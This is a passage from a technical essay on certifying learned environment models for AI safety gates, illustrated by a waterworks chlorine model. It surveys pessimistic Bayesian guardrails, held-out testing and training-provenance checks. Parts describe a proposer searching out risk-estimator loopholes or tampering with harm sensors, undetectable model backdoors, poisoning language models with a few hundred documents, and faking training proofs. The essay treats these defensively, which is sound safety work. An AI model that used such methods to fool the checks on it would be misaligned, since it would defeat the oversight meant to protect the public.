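where Pⱼ(z) is the probability that theory j gives to z, and P*(z) is the probability that the true theory gives to it. To find the expected value, multiply by P*(z) and add up over all possible results. P*(z) cancels, leaving W times a sum of probabilities that comes to 1. If the rivals allow some results that the true theory rules out, the sum comes to less than 1 and W falls in expectation.

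An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 turns this into a bound that covers all future times. If a quantity is never negative and does not rise in expectation, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If a share had more than a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting price, an investor could expect to profit by buying it and waiting, which is impossible when the price does not rise in expectation.

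W starts at 1 / P(T*). So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ × P(T*), which is more than α. The running total never exceeds 1, so a theory with a posterior above α always qualifies for the credible set. The true theory therefore stays in the set, and the highest risk in the set is at least the true risk.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had used the same argument in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* to show that a learner imitating a human keeps the correct description of that human among its leading models. The inequality cannot be tightened in general. Bengio and colleagues show this with an example in which, with probability δ, the truth's posterior falls to about δ times its prior.

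None of these steps requires the theories to be independent. A hundred learners give no more protection than three if the true theory is not among those they learn. Separate training helps only to the extent that it makes the theories more varied, and whether it does so in practice is an empirical question.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and each pull adds random noise. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about the average reward of a typical best arm, so the most profitable arms tend to be the most dangerous.

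There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden lists. The agent starts by considering them equally likely and updates after every pull, for up to 25 pulls. Before each pull, a guardrail (the gate in this experiment) rejects any arm whose estimated risk of explosion is above a limit C. The comparison covered 10,000 episodes and several ways of estimating the risk:

- A guardrail that knew the true list had almost no explosions when C was small. At C = 0.1 it had many, since a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls adds up to a 93% chance of exploding.
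- A guardrail that used the average over all theories had no explosions when C was small and frequent ones when C was larger.
- The pessimistic guardrail depended heavily on α. With α near 1 it rejected few arms, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0 it rejected almost every arm, so the agent was safe but earned very little.

At intermediate values of α, the pessimistic guardrail performed about as well as the average, and sometimes led to both more explosions and lower rewards. When α was large, it usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a true 50% chance of exploding.

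With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005, a range where the guardrail rejects almost everything. So the experiment supports the bound but gives little reason to think a gate that satisfies it would be useful. In larger problems, the true theory's prior would usually be far smaller than 1/1,024. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems, noting that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

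### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

One suggested remedy is a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, an idea from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The agent in that paper takes its most probable theories until they cover a share β of its posterior, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. It has no separate gate. With the posteriors in the waterworks example, the agent would consider only Constant and Mild at β = 0.9, and would add Steep at β = 0.96.

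Such an agent avoids anything new, so it would learn little by itself. It can therefore hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human operator. At each step it samples one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor from its posteriors. It then estimates how well the mentor would do, and hands over the decision if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero.

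Their safety theorem applies to an event that has never happened, such as the tank running dry. If β is high enough, the agent will, with probability as close to 1 as its designers like, never cause the event unless the mentor has caused it first. The designers do not have to define the event or even think of it in advance, as long as it belongs to a broad class that they chose when setting up the agent's theories. By contrast, a gate with a written safety specification protects only against the outcomes listed in it.

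The drawback is that nobody can compute the required posteriors exactly over such a wide range of theories. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### LawZero returns to a single estimate

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, in June 2025. LawZero received 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments in September 2026, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Its main project is the Scientist AI, which LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes as a generator of ideas checked by a neutral estimator, much as a gate checks a proposer.

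*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal design. A neural network learns to approximate the posterior probability of any statement, including statements about harm. The guardrail uses the network to estimate how much an output would raise the log-odds of harm compared with giving no output, and blocks the output if the rise reaches a set threshold. This single estimate averages over theories, so the guardrail no longer looks for the most pessimistic credible one. For the dose in the waterworks, a perfect predictor would give a risk of 0.021 even if Steep were true.

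A gate that uses the average risk can be safe if its limit is strict enough. The average is at least the true theory's posterior times the true risk, and that posterior stays above δ × P(T*) with probability 1 − δ. With three equal priors and δ = 0.05, the true risk is therefore at most 60 times the average. To keep the true risk below 5%, the gate would have to reject every dose with an average above about 0.0008. That limit would block this dose, but also many that the pessimistic rule allows, including any dose whose risk is 0.002 under all three theories.

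LawZero's paper states safety relative to the posterior, without bounding the true risk, and leaves open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. Its main theorem instead bounds the probability that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to let a harmful plan through. This probability is at most C_bad × R_shell, where R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share.

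Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small. A serious harm would need many coordinated wrong answers, and the training process never rewards the network for the consequences of its answers. But nobody can calculate either number directly. They also assume that many individually acceptable outputs do not add up to an unacceptable risk, and say that designers must check this for each application.

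Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, offers a way to restore pessimism. Heitzig starts from the fact that a forecast can change what it forecasts. If investors read that a start-up has a 90% chance of success, their money may help it succeed, while a forecast of 10% may be just as self-fulfilling. Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities according to a fixed rule, so that it cannot choose between self-fulfilling answers. A Scientist AI guardrail could then act on the highest probability in the set. However, that set reflects the effects of the forecast, so covering disagreement between theories would need a further step.

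### When no theory is true

All of these bounds assume *realizability*, which means that the true description of the environment is among the theories the learner considers and has a prior probability above zero. This assumption is hard to meet even for the simple decay formula. The decay rate k can take any value in a range, but the theorem requires a list of separate theories, each with some prior probability. Engineers could list the values 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and so on, but the real k will almost certainly fall between two of them.

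That miss is small, but a worse one would occur if a storm washed chlorine-consuming mud into the river and Constant, Mild and Steep all left mud out. All three could then wrongly predict that a dose was safe. The highest estimate bounds the true risk only if at least one credible theory gives an estimate at least as high as that risk.

The learner may not even settle on a theory. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a learner with only two theories, that heads has probability p or that it has probability 1 − p. If p = 0.7 and the first 100 tosses give 55 heads, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the learner's odds in favour of the 0.7 theory are nearly 5,000 to 1. A later run of tails can reverse those odds, and the learner becomes almost certain of each wrong theory in turn, infinitely often.

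More data can also make a statistical bound less reliable when the model behind it is wrong. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports simulations that computed a lower bound on the probability that all three parts of a system would succeed. The bound was intended to hold in 95% of runs. With a correct model, it held in 94% to 96% of runs at every sample size. With a wrong model, it held less often as the sample grew, because the estimate became more precise around the wrong value.

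The usual defence of realizability is to consider a vast range of theories. The LawZero paper allows any causal model that someone could write in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which covers every known scientific model. Cohen and Hutter suggest a class that contains every computable model of the world. Classes this large are much more likely to include the true model.

But a longer list leaves less prior probability for each theory, and the theorem ties α to the prior of the true one. A common choice is to halve a theory's prior for every extra bit in its description. A program of 125 characters, at 8 bits each, then has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. The credible set would include a huge number of strange theories, some of which predict disaster from an ordinary dose. So widening the class to make realizability believable also makes the gate more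 cautious until data rule out the strange theories. The town also cannot calculate the right α, because it would need to know the prior of a theory it has not identified.

Another approach is to allow for some error in every theory. *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features* (2026) replaces a single prior and a single likelihood with sets of them and calculates the highest and lowest probabilities they allow. In a simple version, each theory is right except in a share η of cases, where anything may happen. With η = 0.01, a predicted risk of 0.002 could be as high as 0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01, or about 0.012. This would cover mud if storms are rare enough, but someone has to justify the choice of η, as with the error rate e.

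### Loopholes in the risk estimator

With exact posteriors, the bound holds for every action at once, so even a malicious proposer cannot find an action that violates it. A real gate would have to use approximations, probably from a neural network, and the proposer could search for actions where the approximation is wrong. Suppose the network underestimates the risk of one dangerous action in 10,000 and the gate lets that action pass. A proposer that tries 10,000 dangerous actions at random has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes, and a proposer that has learned where the network is wrong would need far fewer tries.

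A proposer might also tamper with the records of harm. While the sensor works, the data cannot distinguish the theory "harm is water below the floor" from "harm is a sensor reading below the floor". Bengio and colleagues point out that if α is small enough, both theories probably stay in the credible set until the first sensor failure. If tampering with the sensor also counts as harm under the water theory, the gate can block the first attempt. If an attempt succeeds, later data come from the faulty sensor, and the water theory may drop out of the set.

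The last open problem in the 2024 paper is how to prevent a proposer from learning the estimator's loopholes. The 2026 paper excludes adversarial queries from its guarantees. As future work, it suggests a second estimator that predicts the error of the first, so that the guardrail can be stricter where its risk estimate is least reliable.

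## The case for held-out testing

Constant, Mild and Steep all left out the mud, so no combination of them could have revealed the omission, but measuring the chlorine after a storm would have. Supporters of held-out testing therefore base their trust in a model on how well it predicts outcomes that were not used to fit it, whoever built it and however opaque it is.

In held-out testing, the certifier freezes the model, gathers fresh outcomes and counts the wrong predictions. This requires only that the test be sound. The certifier doesn't have to understand the model or trust its trainer's claims about it, and the true theory doesn't have to be among those the learner considered. Held-out testing is therefore the obvious choice for a town whose chemists can't read its more precise model.

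Measurement can also show that a model's error estimates are wrong. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined a published type of neural network that predicts a four-legged robot's movements. The network makes five predictions at once, and its developers use the spread between them to estimate uncertainty. The spread was a good guide to which predictions had the largest errors. But the recorded outcome, which came from a physics simulator, lay within one standard deviation only 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. A gate that treated the spread as the range of possible outcomes would have excluded most of the recorded ones.

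### How many clean trials it takes

At the waterworks, one batch of water is one trial. The model predicts a range for the chlorine concentration during the ten hours in the tank, and the trial fails if any measurement falls outside it. A model could pass by always predicting a very wide range, so the certifier also has to check that the gate still allows some doses.

Suppose the model fails on a share p of batches, each independently of the others. The chance that N trials are all clean is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

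(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

If the true failure rate were any higher, the test would have turned up at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one batch an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days |
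| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 342 years |

A single winter, from November to March, has about 3,600 hours, which is enough to support the error rate of 1 in 1,000 used earlier. But for the stronger guarantee, the town needed an error rate of about 1 in 100,000, and a model meant only for winter would take 83 winters without an error to show that.

These numbers apply only if there are no failures. One failure raises the bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N. If the trainer then repairs the model, the repaired version counts as a new model and its count restarts from zero, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

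People can easily read too much into a clean test record. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably less than one per million miles. The record supports that claim with only about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is three per million miles.

More refined statistical methods, such as conformal prediction, turn test data into error bounds without relying on outright failures. The test data must still represent the conditions of use.

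### Failures too rare to test for

The same arithmetic limits testing in aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A computer exactly at that limit fails about once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would still expect to wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that no feasible amount of testing can measure reliability at this level.

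They allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If the computer handles one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time for one copy drops to about 32 years. Chlorine dosing is slow enough, but engineers can't make the water respond faster. The town could run 100 beakers side by side and collect 300,000 results in about three and a half years. But beakers filled from the river on the same day share whatever is unusual about the water that day, and a beaker may not behave like the tank.

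Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. They imagined an observer who starts with almost no opinion about how often a program fails and then sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A winter of 3,000 clean batches therefore gives only an even chance that the next 3,000 will be clean. An observer can be more confident only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe that before testing.

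Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody can know a new system is extremely reliable until it has been in use for a very long time, though they did not deny that such systems exist. Better statistics won't help, they argued, because the evidence is missing. They cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Random testing is even weaker against a fault that someone has hidden behind a rare trigger.

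IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, contains the same concession. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, with the caveat that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate the very highest reliability.

Engineers can design the plant so that no single part has to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance of the time, under which engineers could never assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. The waterworks could install a chlorine sensor at the tank's outlet that triggers a top-up when the level is low. If the model errs on at most 1 batch in 1,000 and the top-up fails on at most 1 occasion in 100, water below the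 chlorine floor reaches the town at most once in 100,000 batches. Testing takes 3,000 clean trials for the model and 300 for the top-up, which the town can manage. The calculation assumes that the top-up is no more likely to fail when the model errs, which is hard to test.

### What makes a trial count

The N in 3/N is the number of *independent* trials. Batches an hour apart aren't independent, because they share the same river and weather. If conditions change only about once a day, 3,000 hourly batches amount to 125 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 2.4%. Singh had 10,000 rows of robot recordings but counted only 20 independent trials, because the rows came from ten episodes that each had room for two non-overlapping test runs. Twenty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 14%.

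The test also has to cover the whole period over which the gate relies on the model. When Singh deleted 30% of the weights in copies of the robot network, the copies kept 90% of the network's advantage over a forecast of "no change" at one step (a fiftieth of a second) ahead, but 39% at two seconds ahead. Similarly, a waterworks model could pass a test of its predictions for the next hour and still be badly wrong about the tenth hour.

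Held-out test results apply only when conditions in use match those in the test, so an error-free winter is no evidence that the model will work in August. The system itself can also change those conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) propose that developers of a learned simulator declare the conditions it was trained for, and that the simulator detect and refuse anything outside them. At the top of their five-level scale, developers must also show that simulated results match real ones under the declared conditions. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that reliable detectors of unfamiliar conditions that work across different kinds of robot do not yet exist.

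A model can even pass without having learned what actions do. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested models that predict how much better or worse a treated group will do than a comparison group in a clinical trial. The test set held 878 such comparisons from 655 trials with results posted in 2023 or later. One model, trained on earlier trials, had 21% less squared error than a forecast that always gave the average effect, but a copy trained without any information about the treatment had 30% less error than that forecast. The model had learned what results usually look like for a given disease and type of measurement, and adding information about the drug made its predictions worse. A large language model given the trial plans did better, with 20% less error when the drug was included than when it was left out.

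The same thing could happen at the waterworks. If nearly every dose last winter was about 1 mg/L, a model that ignores the dose would predict last winter's batches well but be useless for judging a dose of 3 mg/L. The certifier can hide the dose from the model, as Koyun hid the drug, and check whether the predictions get worse. The test should also include batches with deliberately varied doses, though even those may not resemble the doses picked by a planner that seeks out the model's errors.

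Finally, the trainer must never have seen the test data. This is hard to establish for models trained on much of the internet. Koyun tested one language model on 217 comparisons from trials completed after its training data ended. Giving the model the drug's identity reduced its error by 1%, with a margin from −10% to 12%. That margin is too wide to show whether the model's earlier score came from memorization. Singh would not call any recording held out for the released version of the robot network, because there was no record of which rows its developers had used to train it.

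Testing on future data avoids this problem. If the town freezes the model in October and tests it on measurements from the coming winter, the trainer cannot have seen them.

### Why a test set wears out

Reusing a test set can make a pass less reliable. Suppose the trainer submits 20 different models for the same 3,000 test batches, and each model has a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 batches. Each has a 5% chance of getting through all 3,000 without a failure. If the models' failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To keep that overall chance below 5%, the certifier must limit each model's chance to 0.05/20, or 0.25%, which requires about 6,000 batches without a failure.

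That correction is enough if the trainer chose all 20 models in advance. A trainer who sees each score before building the next model can distort the results much more. Given the exact number of failures each time, the trainer could change the prediction for one batch, check whether the number falls, and repeat this for each batch until the model passes the whole test without having learned anything about water.

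Reusing test data can inflate a model's test score even when nobody cheats. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a common routine. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 numerical features and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. Half of the examples were for training and half for testing. The analyst kept only features that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training half. The resulting classifier scored more than 63% on the test half because each feature matched the test labels slightly by chance, and combining 500 of them added up these small effects.

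The remedy is to limit how much the certifier's answers reveal. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the answers so far could have come out in M different ways, the chance of a misleading result grows at most M-fold. Suppose the certifier answers only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. A trainer who reaches the twentieth submission must have heard "fail" nineteen times, so the earlier answers could have come out in only one way. Adapting to them gives the trainer no advantage over choosing all 20 models in advance, so 6,000 clean batches are still enough.

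The Thresholdout algorithm permits many more questions about the test data. It compares a model's average score on the training data with its score on the test data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which the trainer already knew. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about 0.04 of the true accuracy.

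An error of 0.04 is far too large for a gate that has to distinguish 1 failure in 1,000 from 1 in 100. To guarantee an error below 0.001, the theorem behind Thresholdout requires billions of test examples, even for a single question. When failures are rare, the town is better off collecting a fresh test set for each new model.

### A video simulator checked against real robots

The best evidence that a learned model can pass a test of this kind comes from robotics. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) checked a simulator against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The team, at Google DeepMind, built the simulator by further training a video-generation model on robot recordings. Given the first camera images of a scene and a series of planned arm positions, the simulator generates what the robot's four cameras should see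 next.

The team ran eight versions of a robot-control program on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, in the simulator and on real two-armed robots. A typical task was to put grapes into a particular compartment of a box. Simulated episodes lasted eight seconds, and people watched the videos to judge whether the robot had succeeded. The simulator ranked the eight programs accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. The team then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the best program, predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.983, for another simulator, across six programs that each ran in 90 matched sessions.

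Results like these help a developer choose the best of several programs. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats a correct ranking on held-out real runs as the minimum for using a simulator in laboratory work. A gate also has to determine whether a particular action is safe enough, and a simulator can rank programs perfectly while making every task look easier than it is. Robots did better in simulation than in reality in both *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), and a gate relying on a simulator with that bias could approve unsafe actions. The samples are also small. Under the 3/N rule, even if the DeepMind simulator had been right about all 1,600 trials, that would only have ruled out error rates above about 1 in 530.

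Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. When the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and a real robot behaved in the same unsafe way when the team rebuilt the scene with props. This confirmed a prediction of danger, but a gate relies on predictions that actions are safe. To test those, the team would have to carry out many actions that the simulator had cleared and count how many caused harm.

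## The case for tracing the training data and the training run

Testing is weakest against a fault somebody has hidden on purpose, such as one that appears only at a rare combination of dose, flow and temperature. Supporters of tracing therefore want to know where the training data came from and what the trainer did with them. In the strictest form of this view, the gate should not use a model whose origins the certifier cannot check, however well it scores on tests.

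### Faults that nobody can find in the finished model

The theoretical support comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can deliver a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden way of changing its outputs that only someone with a secret key can use. The proofs assume, as much of cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve.

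One of their results, which covers any model, is that a user who can run the tampered model but not look inside it has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from the clean version. Both versions therefore get the same score on a held-out test. For two simple types of model, they proved the stronger result that no efficient test can tell the two versions apart, even with all the weights and all the training data. In these cases, the trainer runs the declared algorithm on the declared data and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. A record of the code and the data would show nothing wrong, so provenance has to cover the random numbers as well.

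*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to a class of deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. Even with unlimited computing power, no test can tell much better than chance whether the trainer planted a backdoor. The backdoor's key gives its holder pairs of very different inputs for which the network's outputs are almost the same. In the waterworks, one such pair might be a cold batch and a hot one.

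Honestly trained networks of this class also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them in a realistic time. A trustworthy record of the random numbers would therefore show that the trainer had no chance to plant a pair and keep the key, but not that the network has no such pairs. That assurance is still useful in a gate, because a proposer with the key could go straight to the inputs where the model is wrong.

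A certifier can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this by replacing one suspect input with several ordinary ones. In the waterworks, if the decay rate k is constant, the concentration left from 3 mg/L after ten hours equals the concentration left from 1.5 mg/L after six hours multiplied by that left from 2 mg/L after four. With k at 0.10, both routes give 1.10 mg/L. If the certifier repeats this with many random pairs and takes the median, a backdoor that affects only rare inputs has almost no influence on the answer.

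The method assumes nothing about the model, but it assumes that the true relationship in the water is close to one of a few simple mathematical forms, which a chemist would have to confirm. The shortcut through 1.5 and 2 mg/L no longer works once temperature and storm mud are also factors.

### Faults that arrive with the data

An honest trainer can also pass on a fault that somebody else put into the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how little bad data this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They added documents to the training text that were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

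The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models harder to poison. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text. If they were of average length, a certifier who read 10,000 random documents would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of them.

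Anthropic describes these as simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives companies' later safety training. The experiments also give no figure for networks trained on sensor logs. They matter here mainly because language models now write many environment models.

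Reading every document would not always help either. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) took a language model that preferred owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, and misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way. The paper was published in Nature in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to Nature Asia's summary, the traits were simple and the mechanism is still unclear.

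Later papers differ on how worrying the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to a network and leaves the rest unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole network, and it usually faded when the model's standing instructions changed between training and testing. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can also pass to the second model, so a test for the first model's own trait can miss some of the effect.

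Such transfer may be rare, but a certifier can guard against it with little effort by requiring a record of which model generated which data. If the waterworks trainer filled gaps in the sensor log with readings from another model, the record should list each of those readings.

### Three claims about a model's origins

"We know where this model came from" can mean that the training data are authentic, that the trainer ran the declared procedure on those data and nothing else, or that the data represent the environment. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false.

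| Claim | Evidence for it | Example of a fault it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The data are authentic | Signed records | Somebody edited January's readings in February |
| The declared procedure ran on these data and nothing else | Proofs of training, sampling audits | The trainer added undeclared data or skipped updates |
| The data represent the environment | Calibration, a plan for what to measure and when, expert judgement | The log contains no hot week |

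A signed record starts at the sensor, which uses a secret key to attach a digital signature to each reading. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the reading since. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) discusses keeping the secret keys in tamper-proof devices such as cameras. A trainer could still drop inconvenient days and present a log in which every remaining reading is authentic, but if the sensor also numbers its readings, a gap in the numbers shows that some are missing.

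For the second claim, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol by which a trainer can convince a verifier of what data produced a given set of weights. The certifier could establish this by repeating the whole run, and for a formula as small as the waterworks model that is probably the best way, since it takes minutes. For a large network, it would take as much computation as the original training.

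Auditing a sample of the training run takes less computation than repeating all of it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which the trainer saves snapshots of the weights during training, and the verifier repeats only the stretches between a few pairs of neighbouring snapshots. Early versions were easy to fool. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented ways to fake the evidence with little computation and concluded that a provably robust version would need a better theory of how training works. Newer designs lock the records before anyone knows which parts the verifier will check. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, for example, combines random sampling from such records with taps on the data centre's network.

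### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine a record of every update with random replay of some of them. A network learns through a long series of small updates. Each update takes the current weights, a batch of data and the optimizer state (running figures that help determine the next step), and it produces new weights and a new state. The system handles each update as follows:

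1. It records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch before the update.
2. It records fingerprints of the new weights and state afterwards.
3. It makes a random draw that depends on everything recorded so far. By this point, the trainer can no longer change the record to suit the draw.
4. If the draw selects this update, the system runs the declared update again and compares the results.
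5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one, so that a change to any old record breaks the chain.

At the end, the certifier checks the chain and confirms that it contains the delivered model's fingerprint. The certifier can also check whether a particular stretch of data was used in training, which would settle whether the batches set aside for a held-out test were in fact held out. Singh could not establish this for the robot network.

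The fingerprint has to be quick to calculate because the system takes one at every update. The system multiplies each row of weights by a few fixed lists of numbers and stores a code based on the sums. For example, if a row has three weights and the list is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), changing any single weight changes the sum. A cheat has to change at least two weights to keep the sum the same, for instance by raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1. With l such lists, a cheat has to change at least l + 1 weights in the row to keep every sum the same. Hiding a change from the fingerprint therefore requires changing more weights, which makes it easier to detect in the replay.

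In the tests, the system replayed 1% of updates. Suppose undeclared data went into k updates, and a replay of any of them would expose it. The chance that no replay hits one is

0.99^k.

For k = 250 this is about 8%. If the certifier replays 2% of updates, it falls to about 0.6%. The trainer cannot keep restarting until the draws miss, because the certifier registers each attempt and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

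The proven guarantee is far weaker against a trainer who designs a change to the weights that keeps every fingerprint the same, because the replay then relies on comparing one randomly chosen weight. If the change affects 1,000 of 2 billion weights, the chance of catching it at a given update is 0.01 × 1,000 / 2,000,000,000, or one in 200 million. Liu and Sharma tested this kind of attack on a network with 100 million parameters. The fingerprints still exposed every altered network, and trying to keep the fingerprint intact left less room to change the network's behaviour. These results are reassuring, but they cover only the attacks Liu and Sharma tried and don't strengthen the proven guarantee.

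They ran the system on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. At the largest size, with the model split across two processors, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. The system almost always caught data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning. The statistical check of Choi and colleagues did not reliably catch added data, because it tests for signs that a network was trained on the declared data, and a network also trained on other data shows the same signs.

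The first of two remaining assumptions concerns the small program that signs the records. It runs on the trainer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge its output, copy its code or modify it. They scramble the code to make this difficult, and they describe part of the surrounding protection as best effort. A town might accept this assumption about a supplier it has worked with for years, but a regulator dealing with an unknown company probably should not.

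The second concerns the weights at the start of training. The system makes no claim about them, so that trainers can also use it to adapt an existing network. The certifier can see the initial weights, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot hide large amounts of information in them without inspection revealing it. This gap is serious because the backdoors that Bogdanov and colleagues describe need only specially chosen random numbers at the start. The 2022 backdoor paper suggests that the certifier could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that they came from a fair draw, or several servers could generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one is honest. If the company starts from somebody else's network, the certifier also needs a record of that network's training.

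### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for the trusted signing program. It lets anyone check that a calculation was correct without seeing the private inputs, and it relies only on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. According to *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025), existing proofs of training show that the trainer reached the final model step by step from a fixed dataset and a random seed. The company could keep both its weights and its data secret.

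Such proofs can include rules about the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the trainer uses a sample that the rules exclude, skips an update or exceeds a quota. These proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of LoRA training takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a ten-day run on the same hardware would take 27 years, whereas Training Witnesses would add two days.

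Proving the training of a whole network is harder still. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, an image network that is small by today's standards. The paper's own system leaves the training run out of the proof. The trainer commits to a set of weights, the auditor then chooses test data, and the trainer proves what score those weights achieve. Proving the main operations takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. This is a useful held-out test for a secret model, but it provides no evidence about where the model came from.

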